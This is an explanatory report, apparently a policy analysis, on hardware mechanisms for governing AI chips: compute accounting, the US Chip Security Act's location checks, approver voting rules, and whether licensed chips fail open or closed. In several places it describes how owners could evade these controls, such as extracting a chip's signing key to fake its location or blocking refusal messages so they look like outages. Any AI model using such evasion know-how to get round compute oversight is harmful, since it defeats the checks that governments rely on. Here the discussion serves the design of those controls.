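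Showing that a company hasn't secretly trained another model above the cap requires more evidence. Petrie and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the owner accounts for all the computation its chips could have performed. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵ in a 30-day month. If the recorded jobs add up to 1.5 × 10²⁵, the owner has to account for the other 6 × 10²⁴, perhaps by proving that some chips were idle. The guarantee processors could check all this and release only a yes or no, but the check would not cover chips outside the system.

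Repeated questions could reveal the figure the method is supposed to hide. A government could ask whether the total was below 10²⁶, then below 5 × 10²⁵, and keep halving the range. Ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The chips would therefore have to reject any question the parties hadn't agreed to in advance. Governments could jointly approve the list of questions, as they would a ruleset, and would then vote on which questions to allow instead of which records to open.

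A chip can run automatic checks only for precisely defined questions, and whether a model is "safe" may not be one of them. Petrie and colleagues also point out that a search for software flaws can look the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. Where an automatic check isn't possible, they suggest letting a representative of the other side read the records in a controlled environment, with the owner watching, and leave with only what they can remember.

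A chip could also give the wrong answer, particularly if it has to recognise a type of work from general patterns. A company wrongly flagged for a violation might have to reveal its real work to prove its compliance. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the company could instead produce a harmless program that triggers the same mistake. They also suggest running improved checks on old logs to find violations that earlier versions missed, which is a reason to keep detailed records even if nobody reads them.

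Part of this approach has reached the prototype stage. Petrie and colleagues cite a test of an AI model run on existing security hardware. It hides the model from the tester and the questions from the developer, and reveals only the result. Such a test is much simpler than accounting for every operation in a data centre. Ansari rates both on-chip metering and flexHEG-based claims as "requires R&D".

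If these answers proved reliable, governments would rarely need to open a record. Joint decryption would be most useful when a chip reported a violation and the company disputed it. Chips would have to keep encrypted records from the start, because nobody could recreate them after a dispute began.

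## The US Chip Security Act and control by one government

Joint control of chips is only a proposal, but the US Congress may soon pass a law that would give one government control over a simpler mechanism. Under the Chip Security Act, advanced AI chips sold abroad would need a way to show that nobody had diverted them to countries such as China. As of December 3, 2026, Congress had not passed the act, and members were still negotiating whether to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

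### What the bill requires

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is that within a year of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow a reliable check on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

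Commerce would choose from about four kinds of mechanism. Bill Huizenga, the Republican who leads the bill with the Democrat Bill Foster, set them out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a similar text that he offered for the House's defence bill in June:

- Auditors periodically visit the approved site and check its chips.
- An American company, or another body that Commerce considers reliable, periodically confirms that it can account for all the chips.
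- The chip answers a signal from a trusted server, which uses the reply to check the chip's location.
- Commerce accepts some other method that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The bill's "attestation" is a confirmation from the company, not from the chip. Only the location check needs the chip to do anything, so Commerce could carry out the law entirely through visits and paperwork.

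Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random. An owner who knows the date of an audit could bring diverted chips back in time for it. The objection is sound, but Commerce could fix the problem by ordering surprise visits.

The location check relies on the speed of light. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives five milliseconds after the server's signal, the chip can be at most 750 kilometres away. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur replied that quickly to a server in Singapore, the reply would show that the chip wasn't in China. The owner could delay the reply, making the chip seem farther away, but couldn't speed it up. A slow reply wouldn't prove that anyone had moved the chip, because the network might just be slow.

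The server also has to know which chip is replying, so the chip would sign its reply with a private key. An owner who extracted the key could leave it on a small computer in Kuala Lumpur and ship the chip to China. The June amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The checks would therefore probably depend on the security of existing chips, which manufacturers didn't design to resist well-equipped owners. Chips in data centres without an internet connection couldn't reply and would need audits instead.

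### One government's choices

The Secretary of Commerce would have to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, but none of them would have a veto, and foreign governments would have no vote. Under the June amendment, Commerce would have to explain how its rules could work in countries with their own data protection laws, and allow some flexibility there. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and could add any country to the list of "destinations of concern", which starts with countries under a US arms embargo.

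The requirements wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States. The Commerce Department could also waive them for exports after giving Congress 30 days' notice. It would first have to find that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers couldn't deal with competition from foreign chips. In a joint system, a government that wanted to relax the rules would need other governments to agree, unless the system accepted any single government's signature.

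The committee's text provides for a report to BIS, Commerce's export control bureau, if a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Companies would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Under the June amendment, Commerce can choose whether to include this reporting rule. Either way, the chip keeps working, so the arrangement is fail-open, unlike an operating licence.

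### Whether the bill requires an off-switch

The bill does not require a way to disable chips remotely. The June amendment adds that nothing in the bill may be read as directing the Secretary to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (limiting where a chip will work). CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes this wording and concludes that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

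The Act doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, but it may still leave the department free to require them. It also preserves the Secretary of Commerce's other enforcement powers under export control law. A future Secretary couldn't claim that the Act required kill switches, but might try to use those other powers to make them a condition of an export licence.

The original bill came closer to calling for such controls. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) directed Commerce to study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips and ways to verify what work a chip was doing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interpreted such modification as slowing chips down or adding a kill switch. The June amendment mentions neither subject, although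 Commerce could still study "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use.

### From May 2025 to December 2026

The bill became slower and more flexible between its introduction and the committee's vote.

| | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism | Location verification for every covered chip | One or more of several mechanisms, chosen by Commerce |
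| Deadline for requiring it | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Deadline for rules on reporting diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Deadline for assessing further mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Adding mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Compulsory, within two years of the assessment | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If the committee's version became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and any further ones as late as December 2030, though Commerce could move faster. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines.

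In 2025, Huizenga first tried to attach the bill to that year's defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). The committee voted on the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) gives the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote.

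In May the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version would require Congress to approve $12 million in spending through 2031. That would fund a small inspection and reporting programme.

By September 23, the chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee had agreed to include Senator Tom Cotton's version in a large package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill. Roll Call describes Cotton's version as requiring location tracking on the chips themselves. Whether the law requires this tracking or relies on audits and company statements matters more than the deadlines, because only the tracking requirement would change the chips, by making every exported one report its location to someone.

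By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). By November 23, allegations about the ties of Nvidia's chief executive to a suspected Chinese spy had given export controls new urgency in Congress. That day, Cotton called on Congress to pass the Chip Security Act (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

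On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The same day, the head of an advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at as much as 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). His estimate covers several bills, so the chance for the Chip Security Act could be higher or lower.

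### Whether chipmakers could comply

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in an interview with MIT Technology Review that November, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

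Foster's account is unconfirmed. He said the representatives never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. As a cosponsor, he also has a reason to present his bill as practical. The association represents companies that would bear the costs.

Nvidia's public actions suggest that it considers some form of chip tracking practical. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. At the end of November 2026 it said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It's less clear whether the tracking would work against an owner trying to defeat it, and Nvidia would not elaborate on whether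 Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling.

Foster also told MIT Technology Review that he planned to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which would be verified before a chip could connect. The requirement resembles the firmware licences that Petrie proposed in 2024, but so far Foster has only announced his plan for the bill.

Such a law would greatly increase the power of whoever issued the licences. Commerce can already change who may buy chips. In January 2026 it eased exports to China, and on November 17 it said it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. After a change like this, a Malaysian data centre can keep using the chips it already has. If those chips needed American operating licences, Commerce could also stop them by declining to renew the licences.

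### China's questions and Nvidia's reply

Chinese officials objected to possible chip tracking before any law required it. On July 31, 2025, less than three months after Huizenga introduced the bill, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and to submit supporting documents. Its notice cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features on exported chips, and unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The notice contained no technical evidence of a backdoor.

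In its blog post against kill switches that August, Nvidia said that its chips had no backdoors and should have none. It distinguished backdoors from optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone. The tracking that Nvidia announced in November 2026 goes beyond such optional software, because the cloud providers concerned will no longer be free to refuse it.

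Some American companies fear that other customers will share this suspicion. In September 2026 industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep Cotton's bill out of the defence bill. They argued that even the impression of growing US government control over American technology would do harm. Roll Call, citing Axios, reported that Anthropic was a notable exception to the lobbying against the chip bills.

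These reactions suggest that chipmakers can lose some trust over the mere prospect of control by one state. But both China and the companies had other reasons to object. Chinese officials have a motive to cast doubt on American chips because China wants its own chip industry to grow, and the companies want to avoid compliance costs.

Nvidia said that licences granted in May 2026 for H200 sales to China had attracted little interest, and that such sales made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the second quarter. Suspicion of hidden controls might have put Chinese buyers off, but they might also have followed official guidance to buy domestic chips, or wanted something newer than the H200.

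The episode is even weaker evidence about joint control. The Act is meant to keep chips away from China, which has no say in it, and it doesn't cover chips in the United States. A joint agreement could give China a vote and bind American data centres to the same rules, so we can't infer from China's opposition to the Act whether it would refuse such an agreement. Some of its public objections also have little to do with chip features, such as its government's complaint, in a statement earlier in 2026 about this and similar bills, of damage to international trade and semiconductor supply chains.

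However, the suspicion of backdoors would remain under a joint system. Giving China a vote on licences or rulesets would limit what the United States could do openly, but it wouldn't show that an American-designed chip had no hidden means of access.

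## Who would hold the approval votes

Any agreement that gave China a vote would also have to specify who else got one. Most published designs do not specify this. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the technology of AI agreements without assessing the institutions behind it. Aarne and Petrie go into the most detail, mainly in an appendix on flexHEG rulesets. No governments have negotiated such an arrangement, so all the voting rules are still proposals or illustrations.

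### What would earn a vote

A party is most likely to get a vote if the others can't run the system without that party. The possible voters differ widely in how much the others need them and in who could hold them accountable for their votes.

| Candidate | Leverage | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| A few major powers | They own or help make most of the chips, and can retaliate if excluded | Their own leaders and, in democracies, voters |
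| Blocs of states | Combined markets, money and chip-making | Member governments, which may disagree |
| All member states, with weighted votes | Little individually, but wide membership makes the rules more legitimate | Each state's own government |
| An international body | Whatever its members give it | Its governing board |
| Companies | They design and make the chips, or own large data centres | Shareholders, and governments whose laws bind them |
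| Independent experts | Reputation | Whoever appoints them |

Control over chip supply is the clearest source of leverage. Belfield notes that the companies behind the most concentrated steps of production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a chip agreement needs the active participation of only a small group of states. Those states could refuse to sell new chips to anyone who rejected the approval system. A buyer couldn't rely on stockpiled chips for long, because newer generations soon outperform them.

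However, controlling an important step in production doesn't guarantee an independent vote. In discussing whether allies could run an AI project without the United States, Belfield notes that its East Asian allies rely on it for defence against China. They might hesitate to vote against the United States, so having five approvers could add little independent judgment.

China doesn't control these steps, but it can build its own chips and stay outside an agreement it dislikes. Belfield thinks an international AI agency would more likely consist of US allies without China, because of general antagonism, China's objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Requiring joint approval among allies could stop one ally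 from acting alone, but it wouldn't assure China about what the allies did together.

An international body could hold the only key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions chips that train only models approved by an international authority. Such a chip would check one signature, and the states would vote on the authority's board. They could then admit a member or change the voting rule without modifying the chips. But the chip couldn't verify that the board had voted, so a director acting alone or a host government that seized the key could produce a valid signature.

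Spreading the keys among several bodies reduces this risk. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes that industrial AI chips run only if three major international bodies, which he doesn't name, all sign once a week. At least one would need to be unaffiliated with any military. This fits his view that militaries are the most likely to be responsible for a catastrophe involving superintelligent AI, and that governments usually exempt their own forces from safety rules.

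Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. A chipmaker with a vote could use it against rules that hurt its sales, or in favour of rules that hurt its competitors. Its home government might also gain a second vote by ordering it to sign or not to sign. Belfield is similarly concerned that companies that build advanced AI, as private actors, would be making decisions that could affect all of humanity.

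Independent experts would have fewer interests of their own, but also little power. If they refused to sign a rule that every government wanted, the governments could replace them. They might be more useful as witnesses, for example by signing only to confirm that the firmware matches its published source code.

### The case for a few approvers who must all agree

Aarne and Petrie start from an arrangement in which every approver must sign a new ruleset. There would be only a few approvers, each a major state or bloc with considerable bargaining power. Manufacturers would load the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor when assembling the device.

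The main argument for unanimity is that it makes the system hard to misuse. The United States and China might both sign a cap on very large training runs, but neither would sign a rule that slowed only its own chips. Petrie and colleagues expect unanimity to keep the rules focused on international security concerns that all the major states recognise.

A veto could also make war less likely. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state that is militarily strong today but falling behind in AI might feel pressure to use its military advantage before losing it. A lasting say over how others use AI would give it less reason to do so. The veto would be written into the chips, so rivals couldn't simply withdraw it once the state had weakened.

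Part of the case for vetoes is Aarne and Petrie's prediction that every major state will insist on enough votes to block new rules, whatever the formal voting system. If they're right, negotiators who start with a supermajority rule may still end up giving several states a veto. The prediction is a reason to expect vetoes, but it doesn't show that they would be good for safety.

### What unanimity costs

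If approval must be unanimous, a new restriction passes only if every approver thinks the danger justifies it. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the approver most willing to take risks therefore largely determines how much risk the system accepts.

Suppose five governments each have a preferred cap on the size of a training run:

| Government | Preferred cap (operations) |
|---|---|
| A | 10²⁵ |
| B | 3 × 10²⁵ |
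| C | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| D | 10²⁶ |
| E | 3 × 10²⁶ |

If the current cap is 10²⁷ and no government will sign a cap below its own figure, the five can lower it only to 3 × 10²⁶, E's preference. A strict starting cap gives the advantage to the most cautious government. If the cap starts at 10²⁴ and no government will go above its own figure, A stops it from rising past 10²⁵. The same five governments, with the same opinions, would end up with caps that differ by a factor of 30, so whoever writes the first ruleset has a great deal of influence.

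Adding approvers makes unanimous agreement less likely. If each approver independently has an 80% chance of accepting a needed restriction, three approvers would all accept it about 51% of the time, five about 33%, and ten about 11%. If four out of five were enough, the chance would be about 74%. Real governments don't decide independently, and a serious accident might persuade all of them at once, but the restriction would then come too late to prevent that accident.

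Decisions also become slower, which Aarne and Petrie consider a problem because AI develops quickly. Signatures make late compromises especially awkward, because if nine governments have signed a ruleset and the tenth wants one number changed, all nine have to sign again.

A veto would be particularly dangerous if held by a state that had secretly broken the system. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that finds a flaw that lets it quickly unlock a very large number of chips. If it could also block changes to the ruleset, it could stop the other states from loosening the restrictions on their own chips to catch up. They think even the possibility of this could deter many key states from joining an agreement based on rulesets. With a supermajority rule, the other states could change the ruleset without the cheater's signature.

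### One vote for many small states

Small states have little reason to join a system in which a few powerful states write all the rules. Belfield expects his proposed chip agreement to face a complaint often made about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides states into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. He suggests that large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent limits on their access.

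Small states could benefit from the system even without a vote. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEGs would let small states trust more powerful states' promises about their use of AI. Dalrymple proposes that the hardware could stop anyone from using a powerful new model until its developer had shared it with every party to the agreement. Each party could then run the model on its own chips, and the developer couldn't withdraw access later. But states without a vote would have no direct way to stop the major powers from changing such rules.

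As a remedy, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting the smaller states act together as one approver. They don't specify how these states would decide. One possibility is a joint signature, which the chip would process as a single approval.

For example, suppose the approvers are three major powers and a group of 30 small states, and all four must sign every new ruleset. The group's internal threshold then matters to the whole world:

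| Small states needed to sign | Small states needed to block every rule change |
|---|---|
| 16 of 30 | 15 |
| 20 of 30 | 11 |
| 30 of 30 | 1 |

With a threshold of 20, any 11 small states could stop the other 19 and all three major powers from changing the rules. If all 30 had to sign, each small state would have as much blocking power as the United States or China. A simple majority would make blocking harder, but a major power would then need to win over only 16 governments to get the group's signature.

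A major power with its own veto would gain little by persuading the group of small states to refuse a rule, except that the group would take the blame. It would gain more by pressing those states to sign a rule that harmed them, because the group's veto is their only protection. A joint signature normally hides who took part, so the group would need to publish its votes for citizens to know what their governments had approved.

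The collective vote gives small states a stake in the system, but it also adds another party that can refuse. If each approver independently has an 80% chance of accepting a necessary restriction, going from three approvers to four lowers the chance that all of them agree from 51% to 41%.

### Supermajorities and weighted votes

The main alternative Aarne and Petrie consider is k-of-n approval by a majority or supermajority, possibly with more votes for some states than for others. One reluctant government could then no longer block everyone else, unless it had enough votes to do so alone. The other states could also restrain a member that was becoming too powerful.

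A coalition could write rules that mainly harm one state. Aarne and Petrie suggest it might do so over a political dispute or to make a leading AI developer share its technology. They add that states might still accept supermajority voting if they were unsure enough whether they would be the target. A middle-sized state seems more likely to accept it on those grounds than the United States, which can easily foresee that others will want its technology.

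If there are n votes in total and k are needed to approve a rule, blocking it takes n − k + 1 votes, one more than the n − k that Aarne and Petrie give. The difference can decide whether a single state has a veto. With three equal approvers and a threshold of two, their figure would give every state a veto, but none has one, because any two can outvote the third.

The mistake is easier to miss with weighted votes. Suppose five approvers have 20 votes between them, and a new ruleset needs 15. The published figure for the number of votes needed to block it is 20 − 15 = 5, but the correct figure is 6.

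| Approver | Votes | Votes held by the others | Can it block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 14 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 15 | No |
| C | 4 | 16 | No |
| D | 3 | 17 | No |
| E | 2 | 18 | No |

B's five votes do not give it a veto, though B might have negotiated for them believing they did. The other four approvers have exactly the 15 votes needed to pass a rule against it. For a veto, B would need either a sixth vote, with the total still at 20, or a threshold of 16.

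The United States already holds such a veto at the International Monetary Fund. The Fund's most important decisions require 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, so the other members can't pass them alone.

More votes don't always give an approver more power. In the example, B has one more vote than C, but either can block a rule by joining with any other approver. D has one more vote than E, but either can block a rule only with the help of A, B or C. B's and D's extra votes therefore make no difference to any outcome. Governments would need to work out which coalitions could win before agreeing to an allocation.

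They would also need to decide how to weight the votes, which Aarne and Petrie leave open. Weights based on population would favour India and China. Weights based on the number of AI chips a state owns would favour the United States and reward states for buying more chips, even though the agreement is meant to limit dangerous computing. If each member had one vote, states with hardly any AI chips could write the rules for the states with most of them.

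A state with several votes could give them to independent representatives who might disagree. This would make the system less dependent on any one government's wishes. But Aarne and Petrie expect states to pressure their representatives to vote together. A chip that verifies six signatures has no way to check whether the six signers decided independently.

### Licences that any major state can sign

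For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest nearly the reverse of unanimous signing, since a signature from any one major state would be enough.

A new ruleset needs every approver's signature and a licence needs only one, so that in both cases a new restriction on a user requires the agreement of all the major states. The thresholds differ because the old ruleset can continue if approvers can't agree on a new one, whereas a chip that gets no licence stops.

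How well this protects users depends on who is in the set. If four of five licensing states are close allies, a company they all want to shut down has to rely on the fifth for a licence. Adding a rival state would make rulesets harder to agree on but licences a better protection against abuse. An agreement could therefore have two lists, with a few approvers for rulesets and a larger, more politically varied group for licences. The longer list would also give thieves more keys to try to steal.

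Governments would also lose some power at home. If Germany refused a German company a licence, the company could ask another approver. The German police could still shut down the company's data centre, but they couldn't reach chips smuggled abroad, and one sympathetic state could keep those running too.

Aarne and Petrie describe another option, in which a chip needs a licence from the government of the place where it is meant to be used. A government would then have no direct control over chips licensed elsewhere, but it would have considerable power over users at home. It could, for example, stop a company's chips from working because the company supported the opposition.

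Buterin's proposal in *d/acc* guards against favouritism differently. All three international bodies would have to sign each week, and their signature would work on every chip in the system, so they could not practically keep one chip running without keeping all of them running. This would prevent a government from exempting its own military, or a group of governments from shutting down a single company. However, the bodies also couldn't refuse a licence to particular chips that had gone missing.

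Any one of the three bodies could stop every industrial AI chip in the system within about a week by not signing. Buterin wants a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI becomes critically dangerous. A licence that any major state can sign would be almost useless for this, because a single state that disagreed could keep the chips running by continuing to sign.

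### A mutual veto

Governments could also use licences to stop any one of them from getting too far ahead in AI. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the other blocs' AI computing power. With two blocs, both would have to sign the licences for the affected chips. If either bloc could license the chips alone, neither could disable the other's. The same chips therefore couldn't have both a mutual veto and the protection of licences that any one state can sign.

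Aarne and Petrie don't expect blocs to use the veto regularly. Its purpose would be to help a lagging bloc negotiate for the leading bloc to slow down or share its technology. They compare it to mutual assured AI malfunction, an idea from *Superintelligence Strategy* in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects to deter any state from seeking dominance in AI. Withholding a signature would be less likely to start a war than attacking a data centre.

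Suppose the leading bloc has 1 million AI chips, the lagging bloc has 300,000, and 80% of each bloc's chips need both signatures:

| | Leading bloc's working chips | Lagging bloc's working chips |
|---|---|---|
| Both blocs sign | 1,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Only the lagging bloc refuses | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Both blocs refuse | 200,000 | 60,000 |

If only the lagging bloc refused, it would move ahead, giving the leader a strong reason to retaliate. If both refused, the leader would keep its proportional advantage, but each bloc would lose four-fifths of its working chips. The lagging bloc would have given up the use of 240,000 chips to deprive the leader of 800,000. That might be worth it to a bloc that feared the leader's next AI system, but less so to one whose economy relied heavily on AI.

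Lagging states would gain most from a veto if they obtained it early. A leading state might instead offer a narrower promise not to develop technology that could defeat other states' nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie point out that this promise might not cover unforeseen technologies. By the time those appeared, the lagging states could be too far behind to bargain effectively, so they may prefer to press for a veto while they still have military and economic influence.

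Leading states would much prefer the narrower promise, if they could make it credible, because it would let them keep most of the benefits of their lead. Under a mutual veto, they would have to restrain their AI development, share its results or risk losing the use of their chips. A rival could also threaten a shutdown over an unrelated matter, such as trade. But a mutual veto would give rivals less reason to attack leading states out of fear, and leading states would have their own veto if another bloc caught up.

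A more limited veto might apply only to training runs that go beyond existing models, or to much larger deployments of current ones. Aarne and Petrie think this would be harder to implement, since the chips would have to detect such work. They also suggest that approvers could have a veto over chips used for AI research, while other chips run existing services under fixed rules. A threat to stop only research would be more credible, because carrying it out would do less damage to ordinary users on both sides.

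Any of these vetoes would weaken if a bloc could replace its chips. Petrie and colleagues note that states able to produce chips could gradually leave an agreement by making new ones without flexHEGs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could spread the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone. No state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for them, but the American allies that Belfield lists come much closer to having one as a group.

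## What the chips do when approvals stop arriving

Under any voting arrangement, a chip's permission will sometimes expire before a new one arrives. The chip can then stop (fail closed), carry on (fail open) or do something in between, such as running only small jobs. Its designers have to choose in advance because the chip may be unreachable later. None of the jointly controlled designs compared here has been built.

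### Three causes of silence

In an outage, the approvers are willing to sign, but a cable has failed, a signing computer has broken down or an attacker has cut the link. Petrie recommends preparing backup routes, such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices.

In a deadlock, the approvers can't agree on what to sign. Two of five governments might want to lower a training cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, while the other three want to keep it where it is. All five might prefer the old rules to a worldwide shutdown, but the old rules are about to expire and no new text has enough support.

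The third cause is deliberate refusal. An approver may withhold its signature because it has learned that current AI research is dangerous and wants the research to stop. It may also do so to get something unrelated, such as a trade concession.

When approvals stop arriving, a chip can detect only that its allowance is running out, not why. Ideally, it would keep running through an outage, keep the old rules during a deadlock and stop if approvers had found a real danger. But its owner can block any message announcing a refusal. The owner could also block a regular signal sent to show that the connection works, which would otherwise let the chip treat a missing licence as a refusal. With both blocked, a refusal looks like an outage, so any extra time that chips get during outages is also available to an owner who disconnects them from the network.

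### The case for stopping

Failing closed prevents an owner from evading control by cutting a chip off from the approvers, because this also cuts the chip off from new licences. Petrie calls his off-switch a dead man's switch, the name for a control that stops a train if the driver lets go.

Regular renewal also lets approvers change their minds. Aarne and Petrie consider treating each approver's power to halt the whole industry as a benefit, since AI development would continue only while every major state consented. They say some could see this requirement as justified because AI development might affect all of humanity.

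This argument is much stronger when applied to research into new systems than to existing services. A state can reasonably want a say in whether a rival builds a model more powerful than any before it, but it's harder to see why that state should have a regular vote on whether a hospital abroad may keep using a scan-reading model it has used for two years.

In *d/acc*, Buterin argues that merely having the ability to pause AI would do developers little harm until a crisis came. That is true only if chips rarely stop by accident.

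### The case for carrying on

If chips stop working when approvals stop arriving, one fault in the approval system could interrupt hospitals, payment networks and air defences at once. A government that relied on the chips for defence would also have to worry about an enemy attacking the approval system first.

Failing open also makes threats to withhold a signature less useful, because the chips keep running without it. If a missing signature would stop everyone's chips, any approver whose signature is essential can demand concessions in return for signing, and its bargaining position improves as the expiry date approaches.

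If a chip fails open, meaning it keeps running after an approval expires, the effect depends on the kind of approval. A chip with an expired ruleset can keep following the old rules, so some limits remain. An expired operating licence would leave no limits, so an owner could escape the requirement by never renewing. Such a licence is therefore of little use unless its expiry restricts the chip in some way.

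States could still accept chips that fail open if they relied on warning and retaliation. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner locks its own chips to a ruleset for a fixed period and can prove to others that it has done so. The lock ends with the period, so participants could promise to renew well before then. For example, two states might commit their chips until the end of December and promise to renew by the end of September. If one state doesn't renew, the other has three months' notice before the first state's chips are unlocked. Each state may want the other to commit first, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that they take turns, each committing some of its chips at a time.

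A chip could also slow down instead of stopping. In a RAND licensing design that Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. This is severe for small users but lenient for very large ones. A hospital service that needs 50 chips would need 5,000 slowed ones. A company with 100,000 chips, each normally performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would still have the equivalent of 1,000 chips at full speed, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 290 days.

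Chips could also stop when a location server doesn't reply. Petrie and colleagues consider chips that enter a restricted mode unless they can confirm their location with a trusted server. Whoever ran the server could disable a particular chip by not answering it. To prevent this, chips could send their requests anonymously or accept answers from servers run by several states. Petrie and colleagues note that an operator might defeat the anonymity by ignoring every chip that didn't identify itself.

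### How often renewals would fail

Suppose five approvers each independently miss 5% of renewals, and chips need a new licence about four times a year.

| Signatures needed | Renewal succeeds | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 77.4% | 1.1 years |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 11 years |
| 3 of 5 | 99.88% | 216 years |
| 1 of 5 | 99.99997% | 800,000 years |

The first percentage is 0.95 to the fifth power. The figure for three signatures is the sum of the chances that exactly three approvers sign (2.1%), exactly four sign (20.4%) and all five sign (77.4%). Requiring every signature would stop the chips about once a year, even if no government meant to stop them.

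Frequent renewals make small error rates matter more. Buterin's scheme needs signatures from all three international bodies every week, or 156 signatures a year. If each body independently missed one deadline in a thousand, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown each year would be about one in seven.

Political refusals wouldn't be independent, because allies may refuse together and one refusal may provoke another. Suppose three allied approvers have a 2% chance of refusing together at each renewal, in addition to each approver's 5% chance of missing a renewal. Under a three-of-five rule, the chance of failure rises from 0.12% to 2.1%, and the average time between failures falls from 216 years to about 12. The first calculation therefore greatly overstates how safe majority approval would be. Technical faults can be connected too, for example if all five approvers use the same signing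 software.

Governments can also withhold approval deliberately. If every signature is required, any one government can threaten to stop the chips. Under a three-of-five rule, it would need two partners to stop them. Deliberate refusals would therefore probably be more common under unanimity. They may also last longer than technical faults, since a government can keep refusing until it gets what it wants.

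### How long a licence should last

A chip that renewed a 90-day licence yesterday can keep running for nearly three months without another approval, whether approvals stopped because of an outage or because the approvers decided to stop the chip.

The table compares three licence lengths for a company with 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In this example, the company holds no spare licences and approvals stop arriving just after a renewal.

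| Licence length | Longest outage the chips survive | Operations possible after a refusal | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 52,560 |
| 1 week | 7 days | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 52 |
| 90 days | 90 days | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 4 |

With a 90-day licence, the company could start a 72-day training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations after hearing of the refusal and still finish it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, suggests that regulators could delay licences broadly if they found very dangerous AI capabilities. With 90-day licences, they would also need a faster method, such as ordering data centres in their own territory to switch off.

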